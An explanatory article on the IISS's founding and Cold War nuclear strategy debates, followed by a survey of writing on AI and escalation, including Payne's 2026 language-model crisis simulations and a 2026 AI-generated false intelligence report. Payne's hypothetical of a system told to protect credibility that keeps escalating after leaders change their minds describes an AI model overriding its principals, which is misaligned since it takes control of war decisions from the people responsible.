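# Nuclear strategy at the International Institute for Strategic Studies and its work on AI and strategic stability

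## How the institute began and the nuclear ideas it worked with

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a London research institute on defence and international security. A group of British politicians, churchmen, journalists, academics and retired officers founded it in 1958 to study nuclear weapons and their effect on relations between states. It began as the Institute for Strategic Studies and added "International" later (accounts give dates from 1964 to 1971). Its best-known publications are the journal *Survival*, the annual survey of armed forces *The Military Balance*, and a series of short monographs, the Adelphi Papers. These helped to spread the ideas of deterrence, strategic stability and arms control, which now also appear in the institute's publications on artificial intelligence.

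### From Brighton to the Ford Foundation

The institute grew out of a conference on limiting war in the nuclear age, held in Brighton, England, in January 1957. The main witness account is Allin and Howard, an interview that Dana Allin, the editor of *Survival*, held with the military historian Michael Howard in December 2017. Howard, one of the institute's founders, was 95 and recalling events from sixty years earlier, and his interviewer was from the institute. Other records contradict what he said about money.

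Howard remembered three groups that were vaguely aware of one another and shared some members. One met at Chatham House, the Royal Institute of International Affairs, and included the Labour politician Denis Healey, the journalist Richard Goold-Adams and Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, a former head of naval intelligence. The leading figure in the churches' group was George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, who had already been troubled by the bombing of cities during the Second World War. Howard became involved through the Military Commentators' Circle, a dining club of defence correspondents and retired officers formed by the military writer Basil Liddell Hart. Buzzard and Alan Booth, the secretary of the churches' group, did most of the organising.

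Howard attributed the timing of the institute's founding to the hydrogen bomb. People could still think of the early atomic bomb as a larger kind of bomb, he said, since conventional bombing had done more damage to Tokyo than one nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. Thermonuclear weapons ended that way of thinking, and Britain by then had its own nuclear force to worry about. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament started at about the same time, and Howard saw it and the institute as two different social groups' responses to the same problem.

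At Brighton, Howard chaired what he called the junior group, which had to consider what should follow the conference. It proposed a permanent body to collect and spread information about nuclear weapons and their implications for international relations. The conference agreed and set up the Brighton Conference Association to continue the discussion. The historian Hew Strachan gives much the same account in his biographical memoir, *Michael Howard* (2022). He writes that a committee under Howard recommended an independent body that would do for military questions what Chatham House did for foreign affairs, and that Healey secured the money from the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy.

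The size of the grant is less certain. In Howard's telling, Healey asked Shepard Stone of the Ford Foundation for a couple of thousand dollars, and Stone answered that the foundation never gave less than twenty thousand. Powerbase's *International Institute for Strategic Studies* gives larger sums. Powerbase is a campaigning wiki critical of the institute, but here its footnotes cite Healey's memoirs and *The Times* of November 1958. In this account, Healey approached Stone at a meeting in Italy in October 1957 and asked for £1,000 to go on circulating American articles among his associates. Stone named a minimum of $100,000, and the foundation eventually granted $150,000 for three years. The newspaper report dates from the week of the launch, so it deserves more trust than a memory. Howard seems to have remembered the exchange but got the amounts wrong. He did recall that the grant was for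 three years, and that further money depended on the institute achieving something in that time and then becoming international.

The founders chose Alastair Buchan, defence correspondent of *The Observer*, as director. He had worked in Washington and knew the Americans the institute wanted to bring over. According to The Spectator's (1958) report on the press conference where he introduced the institute, Buchan wanted a centre where journalists and students of strategy could get information, and which would investigate strategic problems of some general significance. It might study how long it takes to train a conscript, for instance, but not how much conscripts are paid.

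Buchan also widened the institute's subject. Buzzard had been interested chiefly in limiting nuclear war. According to Howard and Rhode in *IISS First Thirty Years*, Buchan mocked this as "Buzzardry" and insisted on covering the whole relation between defence and foreign policy. The institute had also intended to study the moral side of the subject, and two officers of the churches' commission sat on its founding council. But Howard admitted in his memoirs, which Powerbase quotes, that the institute soon found it could not keep up this study.

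### What the early publications were for

Most of the serious writing on nuclear strategy was American, and few people in Britain saw it. *Survival* began as a remedy, reprinting articles on nuclear weapons from elsewhere. According to Allin and Howard, the journal took its name from this subject.

*The Military Balance* gave figures for the forces of the Soviet Union and of NATO, the Western alliance. The first edition came out in 1959 and was poorly received. *The Times* doubted its figure of 175 effective Soviet divisions, which NATO had long used to press its members for larger contributions. Raymond Garthoff, who worked in the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1957 to 1961 according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic oral history, told Buchan privately that the pamphlet was "replete with errors" because its compilers had relied on published sources of very uneven quality.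 Garthoff found the edition of November 1960 much more accurate. Buchan promised to check later ones with the British authorities, and Howard wrote in his memoirs of "shadowy figures" who supplied information that made the statistics credible. The statistics improved, but the arrangement was awkward for an independent institute because readers could not see where some of the numbers came from or judge what interest the suppliers had in them.

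The Adelphi Papers followed in 1961. IISS counts Buchan's *The Evolution of NATO* as the first. The series shares its name with the Adelphi, the district off the Strand where the institute had its rooms. Each paper develops one argument at more than article length. Authors may be staff or outsiders, and the views are their own, as in *Survival*.

The institute's early books came out of conferences. The first conference, at Oxford in 1959, brought over American specialists, and Howard noted with pleasure that some of them had not been on speaking terms at home. It led to Buchan's *NATO in the 1960s* (1960), on whether American nuclear weapons could protect Western Europe and whether the Europeans should have their own. The second, at Oxford in 1960, dealt with arms control. Its rapporteur was Hedley Bull, a young Australian who taught at the London School of Economics. The conference led to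 his book *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), which Howard considered the most influential of the institute's early books.

### Deterrence, stability and escalation

Bull's argument depends on a few concepts that strategists on both sides of the Atlantic were working out in the late 1950s. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Nuclear weapons can do this only if some would survive the attack, so deterrence depends on a country's *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A large force that an enemy can destroy on the ground deters poorly and may even make an attack more likely.

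*Strategic stability* is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first during a crisis (*crisis stability*) or to build more or new weapons out of fear (*arms-race stability*).

A constructed example, with invented numbers, shows how the two are connected. A country has N hidden launchers. An attacker locates a fraction f of them and destroys each located launcher with probability k. On average the attack destroys Nfk launchers, and the number that survive is

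N(1 − fk).

Let N = 100 and k = 0.8. If the attacker can locate a fifth of the launchers (f = 0.2), 84 survive. If it can locate nine-tenths (f = 0.9), 28 survive.

If 84 of the 100 launchers survive a first strike, the attacker has gained little by going first, and the owner can wait and check a doubtful warning. If only 28 survive, the attacker may hope to intercept or endure the retaliation, particularly if it thinks war is coming anyway and that the alternative is to face all 100. The owner knows it may lose 72 launchers by waiting, so it has a reason to fire them first, perhaps on a false warning. The attacker knows this too, which gives it another reason to strike quickly, so the pressure can build even if neither government wants a war.

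Only the attacker's knowledge has changed, while the launchers and the attacker's weapons have stayed the same. Equal numbers on the two sides therefore do not guarantee stability. Belief matters too, since an owner who wrongly thinks the enemy has found its launchers will feel the same pressure as one who is right. The owner could also build more launchers. With f still at 0.9, it would need 300 to be sure of 84 survivors, and a rival that saw 200 new launchers appear would probably respond. Poor crisis stability would then have led to an arms race. Hiding the launchers better, for example on submarines, would achieve the same result without adding any.

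The formula gives only an average, assumes that the attacker has warheads to spare, and doesn't show how many surviving launchers are enough to deter. Twenty-eight surviving launchers could still destroy 28 cities, which might be enough to deter a cautious leader. But a surviving launcher is useless if no order reaches it. That depends on *nuclear command and control*: the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use.

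*Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone chose it. *Inadvertent escalation* happens when one side acts deliberately without foreseeing the effect on its opponent. For example, a government may disperse its launchers during a crisis only to protect them, but its opponent may think it is preparing to attack.

### Bull's case against general disarmament

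Bull came to the subject in 1956, when Philip Noel-Baker, a former Labour minister and lifelong campaigner for disarmament, hired him as a research assistant to read the records of the disarmament conferences of the 1930s. Robert O'Neill, later a director of the institute, writes in his chapter of *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008) that Bull found the great powers' positions had stayed far apart and had moved further apart as tension rose. The two men parted in 1957. Noel-Baker published *The Arms Race* in 1958 and won the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. Bull attacked the book in a long review, and the institute then gave him a study group, which met every few weeks to discuss his drafts. According to *Hedley Bull* (Krepon, 2012), its members included the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter, as well as Noel-Baker himself.

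Bull held that political conflicts cause arms races and sustain them, so removing the weapons would leave the conflicts unresolved. He concluded that as long as governments have enemies, they and their voters will want the means to defend themselves. He thought a world authority strong enough to make those means unnecessary could also oppress everyone, and he preferred a world with several centres of power, even if that meant occasional wars. In his 1959 review he went further and wrote that disarmament would "corrupt" international society. The later article *The corruption of international society* compares this claim with the views of working diplomats.

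Noel-Baker had argued that if war is an anachronism, armaments must be one too. Bull countered that war between the great powers had become an anachronism because the weapons were so frightful, and that a less frightful war would be more likely.

Bull held that arms do not cause war by themselves, but he differed from the defenders of the arms race in arguing that some kinds and deployments of arms make a decision for war more likely. In the example of the launchers, the owner is in far more danger when the enemy has found ninety of them than when it has found twenty. Opponents who disagree about everything else can still share an interest in avoiding that position. *Arms control* is restraint between opponents, based on such an interest, in what weapons they hold or how they use them. It does not require disarmament. Bull's own definition, which Krepon quotes, covers the level of armaments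 and also "their character, deployment or use". Opponents can exercise this restraint through a treaty, which normally calls for *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. A government can also hold back without a treaty if it expects its opponent to do the same.

In a 1983 article, which O'Neill summarises in Bell and Thatcher, Bull looked back on this approach and said its most important immediate goal was to stabilise mutual deterrence between the superpowers. That goal led him to oppose defences against nuclear missiles, because a country that could shoot down the 28 enemy missiles that survived its first strike would have much less reason to hold back from striking. Many people find it perverse to oppose such defences.

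The theory's weak point is its first premise, that politics drives the arms race. If so, politics also governs arms control, and opponents will find agreement easiest when relations are good and they need it least. Bull conceded much of this, writing that no technique could insulate a military balance from what states might later want to do. He was also less confident about deterrence than his case against Noel-Baker might suggest, and in 1974 he warned against taking the stability of the nuclear balance for granted. A supporter of Noel-Baker could fairly reply that deterrence is a poor thing to rely on for ever because it has to work every time.

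Howard, a friend of Bull's, said in Allin and Howard that Bull's book had a "terrific effect", though more on academics than on statesmen. Bull did get a hearing in government when he became the first head of the British Foreign Office's research unit on arms control and disarmament in 1965. Others shared his ideas. The American journal Daedalus had published an issue on *Arms Control* (1960) with essays by Schelling, Henry Kissinger and Herman Kahn. Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* at about the same time as Bull's book. Krepon thinks Schelling and Halperin's book is much the clearer of the two.

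Bull accepted nuclear weapons for deterrence but not for combat, because he expected even small ones, used early in a war, to set off an escalation that would end in catastrophe. He therefore wanted both alliances to promise not to use them first. He never persuaded NATO, whose governments thought their conventional forces too weak to stop a Soviet attack and regarded the threat of first use as a vital part of deterrence. The disagreement was largely about whether anyone could keep a nuclear war limited once it had begun, a question that Schelling and later Desmond Ball took up in Adelphi Papers.

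## Can nuclear war be controlled? Adelphi Papers of 1965 and 1981

Bull expected any use of nuclear weapons to end in catastrophe. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who had sat in Bull's study group, asked how governments might stop a nuclear war after it had begun. His Adelphi Paper *Controlled Response and Strategic Warfare* came out in June 1965, though his list of his own works, *Publications* (2004), gives its title as "Strategy of Flexible Response". He treated the subject at greater length in a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966).

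The chapter starts from a June 1962 speech by Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, who said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's military forces and not at its civilians. An enemy whose cities were still standing would have a strong reason to spare American ones. Schelling saw this as extending deterrence into the war itself. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic noisy* (2026), he describes live cities as hostages and "a means of influence over the enemy himself".

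The argument for controlling a nuclear war treats the opponent's cities as hostages, which are useful only while they survive. A government that destroys them on the first day has little left to threaten and gives its opponent no reason to stop. It should therefore spare the cities, keep weapons in reserve and offer terms. The same logic suggests sparing the enemy's leaders and their communications, since somebody has to accept the terms and order a ceasefire.

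The physicist Leo Szilard had proposed that the United States publish a "price list" of the Soviet populations it would destroy for an attack on each country under its protection, and that it accept the loss of an American city in return. Schelling disagreed, according to Anne-Marie Slaughter's introduction to the 2020 edition of his book, because he wanted governments to get influence from nuclear weapons without using them.

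Carter (1985), a physicist who later became American defense secretary, explained in *Scientific American* that a proportionate reply is possible only if leaders have a clear idea of the damage they have suffered, their counterattack resembles the one they had in mind, and the enemy's leaders recognise it as proportionate. Schelling called the process "inherently frantic" and pointed out that the people conducting it would never have been through such a crisis before. That could be a reason to prepare in advance or to doubt the whole idea.

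### What a limited war would depend on

Desmond Ball, a strategist at the Australian National University, doubted that nuclear war could be controlled. His Adelphi Paper *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981) examined the equipment that would have to carry the orders. The title of Kampmark's obituary essay, *The man who sank the myth of controlled nuclear warfare* (2016), overstates Ball's success, since American governments went on planning limited nuclear strikes. LIN, a contributor to an MIT mailing list, summarized Ball's argument in *long... paper on controlling nuclear war* (1983).

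American doctrine had moved since 1962 from flexible response towards prevailing in a long nuclear war. Under the older doctrine of massive retaliation, nuclear command and control had to survive only long enough to pass on one order. The new doctrine required strikes on particular targets at particular times, so leaders would need fresh information, perhaps for weeks, and two-way communication with their own commanders and with the enemy. Extra equipment had been a backup under massive retaliation, but planners now built each new capability into their plans, which came to depend on nearly all of the equipment.

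The same communication links can be reliable enough for general retaliation but far too unreliable for controlling a nuclear war. Suppose five links connect the leaders to their forces, and each has a 0.8 probability of surviving an attack, independently of the others. An exact, timed strike that needs all five links will work with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. An order for general retaliation that needs any one of them will get through with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 0.9997. In a real attack, one explosion could knock out several links together, which would narrow the gap.

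Ball went through the American system part by part. In LIN's condensation the main weaknesses are these:

| Part | Use in a limited war | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Four command centres on the ground | Protect the leaders; hold the hot-line terminals | Accurate missiles can destroy them as easily as missile silos |
| Airborne command posts | Take over from the ground centres | Aircraft must land, and they need runways and depots; cramped cabins limit the staff's work |
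| Satellites | Intelligence, communications, navigation | Sensitive sensors overload; Soviet weapons can reach low orbits; the few ground stations have no protection |
| Radar and low-frequency radio | Warning and links to the forces | Both need large antennas, which nobody can harden |
| High-frequency radio | Voice messages | Nuclear explosions black it out |
| Cables and microwave towers | Messages over land | Ground bursts cut buried cables; saboteurs can reach the towers |

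The hot line to Moscow had its American terminals only in those command centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut the connection when the two governments most needed to talk. Satellites were also vulnerable. In 1975, natural gas flares had accidentally blinded two American ones for a time.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion threatened nearly all electronic equipment at once. The pulse is a short, strong burst of radiation. Long cables, large antennas and metal aircraft bodies collect it and pass damaging currents into the electronics. Most American equipment had no protection, and engineers could not run a full-scale trial to find out how bad the damage would be because the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

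Even if the Soviet Union left the command system alone, strikes on other targets would black out radio, ruin unprotected electronics and flood the remaining channels with messages. Ball thought a deliberate attack on the system more likely, because Soviet doctrine had always called for one. He estimated that 2 per cent of Soviet warheads could reduce the system's capacity below what a measured response required. Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, another 1981 Adelphi Paper, put the Soviet total at about six thousand warheads, so the attack would take roughly 120. Some American bombers would then miss their part in the plan, and some submarines would get their orders late. The American response would therefore differ from the one the president had chosen, and the Soviet Union would have to guess what he had meant by it.

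Ball doubted that a nuclear war could be controlled even if the equipment worked. Nuclear strikes would probably follow heavy conventional fighting, with the public demanding revenge or an end to the war, and civilian leaders, generals and rival services disagreeing about what to do. Leaders who expected to lose contact with their weapons would also be inclined to fire them before that happened. The owner of vulnerable launchers faces the same pressure, but here the launchers themselves may be safe and only communication with them is in danger.

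The institute had published similar doubts in its own name a year earlier, in its annual *Strategic Survey*. Mather's *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a report for *The Observer* in July 1980, said the survey judged that leaders were unlikely to have enough information for full control after 50 to 100 detonations. The survey's reasons were much like Ball's. About 70 per cent of American military communications went through satellites, and a one-megaton explosion 200 miles up in daylight would disrupt high-frequency radio as far as 1,500 miles away. The survey also looked at the Soviet side, which matters because one government cannot limit a war alone. Moscow had 75 underground command posts within its ring road and shelters for about 110,000 officials across the country. But the Soviet system depended on orders from the top, and a single cut in the chain of command could paralyse the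 forces below it.

Ball concluded that a president would in practice have two choices, large-scale retaliation or none, and that spending on very accurate missiles for limited strikes was therefore largely a waste. He did not think that a few explosions would bring down the whole American system, or that the order to retaliate would fail to arrive. But he thought better equipment would not help much, because many of the system's weaknesses were due to physics and the Soviet Union could cancel improvements cheaply. He wanted more attention to deterrence by non-nuclear means.

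A follower of Schelling could answer that an enemy who wants to keep a war limited has good reason to leave the other side's command system intact. That is true, and Ball's figure of 2 per cent assumes an enemy who attacks that system. But the Soviet Union would have had to abandon its doctrine in the middle of a war, and its restraint would not have prevented the accidental damage. Some of Ball's examples were also specific to their time. Engineers could have put hot-line terminals elsewhere, though they could not have kept an aircraft in the air indefinitely or made a large antenna small.

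### Waltz on fear and caution

Routledge (2006) reprinted Ball's paper alongside *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, which takes a far more hopeful view of the same danger. In it, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely. He did not favour a rapid spread, which might leave governments no time to adjust.

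Waltz argued that a government may gamble on a conventional war because, though unsure of winning, it expects to survive defeat. In a nuclear war, it can't be sure of surviving. It needs no careful estimate to see this, because losing even two cities would be a disaster. He concluded that a would-be attacker will hold back even if retaliation is possible but not certain. Waltz expected this to restrain all rulers, including unpleasant ones, and wrote that nuclear peace depends on "their aversion to running catastrophic risks", whether or not they are rational.

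On this view, a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack. Waltz imagined a poor country with ten real weapons and ten dummies that lets its neighbours suppose it has more. An attacker would have to be certain that it knew how many weapons there were and where each one was. In 1962 the American air force promised that it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not promise to destroy the rest. Waltz applied the same test to China, which according to a 1979 study had 120 to 160 missiles of doubtful reliability and 80 obsolete bombers. The study raised the concern that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz answered that locating "virtually all" of them would not reassure anyone in Moscow.

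In the 2008 preface to his book, Schelling recalled that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although they knew it had nuclear weapons. Waltz's paper held that nuclear threats protect a country's undisputed territory but not land it has occupied, and Egypt and Syria attacked occupied land. Waltz may well be right, but his distinction makes the theory harder to test, because one can always decide after an attack that the interest at stake was not vital.

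Ball's argument does not undermine Waltz's main one. If nobody can control a nuclear war, leaders have more reason to avoid one, and Waltz's deterrence needs only the possibility of retaliation, which Ball granted. The two disagree about what happens if deterrence fails. Waltz expected that "a few judiciously delivered warheads" would sober everyone and lead to rapid de-escalation, and he assumed that the United States would strike military targets first, then industry, and cities last. He insisted that this was not a plan for fighting a nuclear war. Yet the de-escalation he expected would require sensors to show what has happened, communications with the forces, and a way to tell the enemy that the strikes can stop. Ball had just explained why those might be missing, and Waltz offered no evidence that they would survive.

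### Errors below the leaders

Waltz listed three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack, its survival must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must not be possible to fire it by accident or without authority. Most of his paper concerns rulers' calculations, but large organisations handle the weapons, and they make mistakes even when the ruler is very careful.

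Scott Sagan, an American political scientist who debated Waltz for years, is the best-known critic on this point. Johnson's *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* cites Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, among other works, for a long record of computer errors, radar faults and human mistakes in nuclear command systems. Johnson also gives the example of the Vandenberg air base in California, which test-fired an intercontinental missile at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet observers could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. Waltz used the same crisis as proof of caution and told his readers to think of Kennedy and Khrushchev, but the test went ahead even though both men were cautious.

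Waltz answered such worries by arguing that every nuclear country had gone through a period with crude forces and had so far kept control of them, even when relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China were at their worst. He added that a small arsenal is easier to look after than a large one. New nuclear states would need trained scientists and engineers to have weapons at all, and would have "every incentive" to take care, since an accident could bring retaliation.

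The point about size is fair, but the rest is weaker. An organisation can have an incentive to be careful without being able to be, and some precautions work against each other. For example, a government that scatters and hides its weapons so that they survive an attack has more people in more places to supervise. Thirty-five years without a nuclear war between states was encouraging, but it was a short record from which to infer a very small risk. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate in The National Interest, reports that Sagan expected deterrence between India and Pakistan to break down eventually.

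Michael Krepon went further and doubted the concept of stability. In *Can Deterrence Ever Be Stable?*, a 2015 article in *Survival* that gives his own view, he called stability the "holy grail" of deterrence strategists. According to the abstract on the website of the Stimson Center, the Washington research institute he helped to found, it has been elusive because nuclear weapons are not stabilising. Another Stimson Center post describes crisis stability and arms-race stability as "aspirational constructs" that make sense in the abstract. Meanwhile, governments buy weapons to destroy the other side's forces and to gain the advantage if a conflict escalates.

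Waltz would have agreed in part. He too blamed the arms race on plans for fighting nuclear wars, and thought that states content with deterrence could stop building. But he expected the newer nuclear powers to be content, and offered China and India as examples. The Stimson Center's post describes both countries as about to follow Washington and Moscow. Krepon's criticism leaves the idea of stability useful for comparing deployments, but it is a reason not to assume that nuclear weapons produce stability by themselves.

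### Two later uses of the argument

Two scholars have since applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence, in journals published by Cambridge University Press. Neither article is the institute's own work.

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, drew on the political scientist Barry Posen, who had traced inadvertent escalation to offensive military doctrines, the confusion of war, and the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures frighten another. Johnson expected AI to aggravate all three. A state might acquire AI-guided conventional weapons for defence, and its opponent might see a threat to its own nuclear forces. The opponent's alarmed reaction would then look like unprovoked aggression, and faster decisions would leave less time to clear up the mistake. Using the 44-rung "escalation ladder" of the American strategist Herman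 Kahn, Johnson argued that AI could add rungs and shortcuts, and leave each side mistaken about where on the ladder the other believes itself to be.

Johnson also took up the idea that a force that depends on one vulnerable resource gives both sides a reason to strike first. Ball had made a similar argument about leaders on the verge of losing their communications, and Johnson extended it to digital information and the AI that relies on it.

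Johnson was writing about systems that armed forces had barely begun to use, and his account of the technology is now dated. His earlier article on delegating decisions to machines relied on game-playing programs from 2016 and 2019, and reported that most researchers thought general AI was at least several decades away. His evidence about people has held up better. He notes that when American Patriot missile crews, who were there to catch the automated system's errors, fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, army investigators found that too much trust in the system was one of the causes.

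In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) concludes that Waltz's argument does not extend to AI under current conditions, and that more AI would not mean more stability. AI could in principle improve warning systems, help leaders rehearse crises and assist with verification, but she thinks these benefits require transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals seldom have. Governments also keep many of their nuclear near-misses secret, so a system built on the known cases would give advice without indicating what was missing.

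Zatsepina describes Waltz's theory as one about rational actors and argues that fast, opaque systems undermine it. But Waltz rested his case in the Adelphi Paper on fear of catastrophe, and an opaque algorithm doesn't make the loss of a city less frightening. Her argument is stronger against his requirement about false alarms, because a leader who dreads nuclear war may still fire if a trusted system reports that missiles are already on their way.

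Zatsepina focuses on Russia. Since 2010, Russian doctrine has used "strategic deterrence" to mean a continuous effort, in peace and in war, to influence opponents by military and other means. This includes pressure that a Western government might not regard as deterrence. Zatsepina connects it with a tradition of deliberate ambiguity, coercive signals and early escalation. Her argument is about the assumptions that designers on each side would build into AI systems, and she does not claim to know what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. If Russia made a move meant to frighten an opponent into stopping, a system working as its designers intended could flag it to Western leaders as a sign that Russia was about to attack.

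## Artificial intelligence and escalation in the institute's publications, 2018 to 2026

*Survival* published *Artificial Intelligence* (Payne, 2018) three years before Johnson's article on inadvertent escalation. In it, Kenneth Payne, a lecturer at King's College London who had written several books on strategy and psychology, argued that AI could change strategy more deeply than nuclear weapons had. This was his own view, not the institute's.

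### Payne's comparison with nuclear weapons

The American political scientist Robert Jervis had called nuclear weapons a revolution because, once both sides had a second-strike capability, the loser of a limited war could still destroy the winner, so neither could risk even a small one. Payne agreed that retaliation had become far more terrible, but he thought leaders still did what leaders had always done: they guessed at an opponent's intentions, threatened and bluffed, often in fear and with poor information. AI might take over some of the work of judging an opponent's intentions.

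Payne expected AI to make deterrence less secure. Shoals of underwater robots, able to detect small distortions in the earth's magnetic field, could wait at bottlenecks in the ocean and make it harder for submarines to hide. In the example of the hundred launchers, this would raise the fraction the attacker can locate. Military strength would also become harder to judge. A crude nuclear arsenal such as North Korea's can deter a much stronger country, but Payne thought a slightly better AI might completely defeat a slightly worse one, and nobody would know before the war whose was better. He thought this uncertainty could lead to brinkmanship and miscalculation.

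He also expected AI to favour the attacker, who has the initiative and gains most from speed. People fight harder to keep what they hold than to take something new, which helps the defender, and Payne thought a machine would lack this tendency. He concluded that AI would make a first strike against a small nuclear arsenal more likely to succeed. This is hard to reconcile with his point about uncertainty. An attacker who doesn't know whose AI is better can't be sure of destroying every weapon, and Waltz argued that such doubt is enough to deter an attack.

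Payne's main point about escalation was that AI has no threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon, which everyone would notice. Armed forces can use AI for anything from supply to nuclear war, so opponents have no obvious line at which to stop. Automated systems responding to each other could start or widen a war before anyone intervened, much as trading algorithms had caused sudden swings in financial markets. Commanders would know this, but they would also know that waiting for a human decision could lose the battle.

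The most original part of the article is about machines carrying out human wishes. People often find out what they want from a war, and how badly they want it, only after the shooting has started. Payne asked whether a machine should act on what its government wanted at the outset, wants now, or may want later. A system told to protect a country's credibility could keep escalating after the country's leaders had changed their minds. Kennedy and his advisers felt their way through the Cuban missile crisis in confusion and fear, which Payne did not regard as a weakness. Game theorists had tried and failed to take the emotion out of nuclear strategy, and he feared that AI would succeed.

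Payne drew his nuclear ideas from the general literature of nuclear strategy. His footnotes cite Jervis, Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*, the British official Michael Quinlan and Lawrence Freedman's history of nuclear strategy. None of the 25 notes cites an Adelphi Paper or an earlier article in *Survival*. Payne wrote that rational nuclear strategy had depended on leaders understanding the stakes and being able to control events, and he thought both debatable. Ball had devoted a whole Adelphi Paper to whether leaders could control events, but Payne didn't mention him.

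Payne based his picture of AI on programs of the time that played Go and poker, and one that beat an experienced pilot in simulated air combat. He called this AI "rather narrow and brittle", but he foresaw an "oracle" that would advise leaders, and he expected it to be free of groupthink, confirmation bias and excessive optimism.

The systems that now give such advice are language models, which learn to produce text from human writing and show some human failings. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play out nuclear crises, and one repeatedly predicted more restraint from its opponents than they showed. He cites his own 2025 paper on prospect theory in language models. Prospect theory describes how people gamble more when they are losing, which is one of the tendencies he had said AI would lack. If the models share it, only speed and initiative would support his claim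 that AI favours the attacker.

### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of human judgement overriding a nuclear warning system is Stanislav Petrov's. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when the Oko satellites reported missiles coming from the United States. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the alert had the system's highest confidence level, and Petrov had orders to pass it up the chain of command at once. He decided it was false and telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alert because it resembled the flames of a launch.

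*Stanislav Petrov*, an article by Bailey on a personal website, gives two reasons for Petrov's decision not to pass on the alert. The system showed only five missiles, though a surprise attack would probably have used hundreds, and the system was new and prone to errors. The Irregular Warfare Center considers that retaliation would have been "almost certain" if he had passed on the alert, but this is a guess, because Petrov had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the alert for the same reasons.

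A constructed example shows why he was right to doubt a system that claimed such confidence. Let p be the chance that an attack is under way before any alarm sounds, d the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and a the share of peaceful occasions on which it gives a false alarm. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

Suppose the chance of an attack at each check (p) is 1 in 100,000, the sensor's detection rate (d) is 99.9 per cent and its false-alarm rate (a) is 0.1 per cent. In ten million checks there will be 100 attacks, and the sensor will catch nearly all of them. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms will therefore be real attacks, although the sensor is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

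The result depends heavily on how likely people thought an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis has raised p to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same sensor means an even chance of attack. Relations between Moscow and Washington were very bad in 1983, so an officer could reasonably have started from a higher figure than in a quiet year. But the small number of missiles was evidence against an attack. If only one real attack in a hundred would open with so few, while false alarms nearly always show just a few, the probability of attack falls from 1 per cent to about 1 in 10,000.

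If a second sensor of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance of attack would rise from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If it did not, the chance would fall back to 1 in 100,000. These figures hold only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. Five launches reported by satellites looking at the same sunlit clouds are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. AI could combine readings from many sensors faster than any officer, and might well lower the rate of false alarms. But its designers would still have no real nuclear attacks on which to measure d, and they would have to supply a value for p.

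### Keeping people able to judge

Three later articles in *Survival* address human judgement from different angles. Nathan Orlando's "Salvific User Error", in *Survival* 68.2 (2026), explores the role of human judgement in averting nuclear use. "Salvific" means bringing salvation, and the phrase fits Petrov well because he made an error by the rules of his post.

However, an army can't rely on its officers to make the right errors. In the example, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right ninety-nine times in a hundred and would miss every attack. With a very reliable system, the opposite danger is that an operator who has never had reason to doubt it may have forgotten how to. According to IISS's summary, Anna Gielas argued in the August–September 2025 issue that the interfaces of AI systems for autonomous warfare must keep people actively engaged, so that they remain mentally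 ready to intervene and free to use their discretion. On this view, rules that require a human decision are not enough. The Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 even though they had the authority to stop the system.

Anwar Mhajne, writing on Gaza and the regulation of military AI in the same issue as Orlando, was concerned with the advice itself. According to IISS, she argues that AI can hide human biases behind an appearance of neutrality and so push aside moral judgement and critical assessment. Petrov could look for a fault in the equipment, but a bias that came from the people who built the system or chose its data may not look like a fault, especially to colleagues who share it.

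An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how an error can get past many readers. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on unnamed sources, says that during the war with Iran a report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

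Biddle's title overstates the facts, since boarding a ship does not necessarily lead to war. People eventually caught the error, as Petrov had. But Petrov knew he was looking at a new machine's output, whereas an officer who receives a written intelligence report may not know how much of it a language model supplied.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

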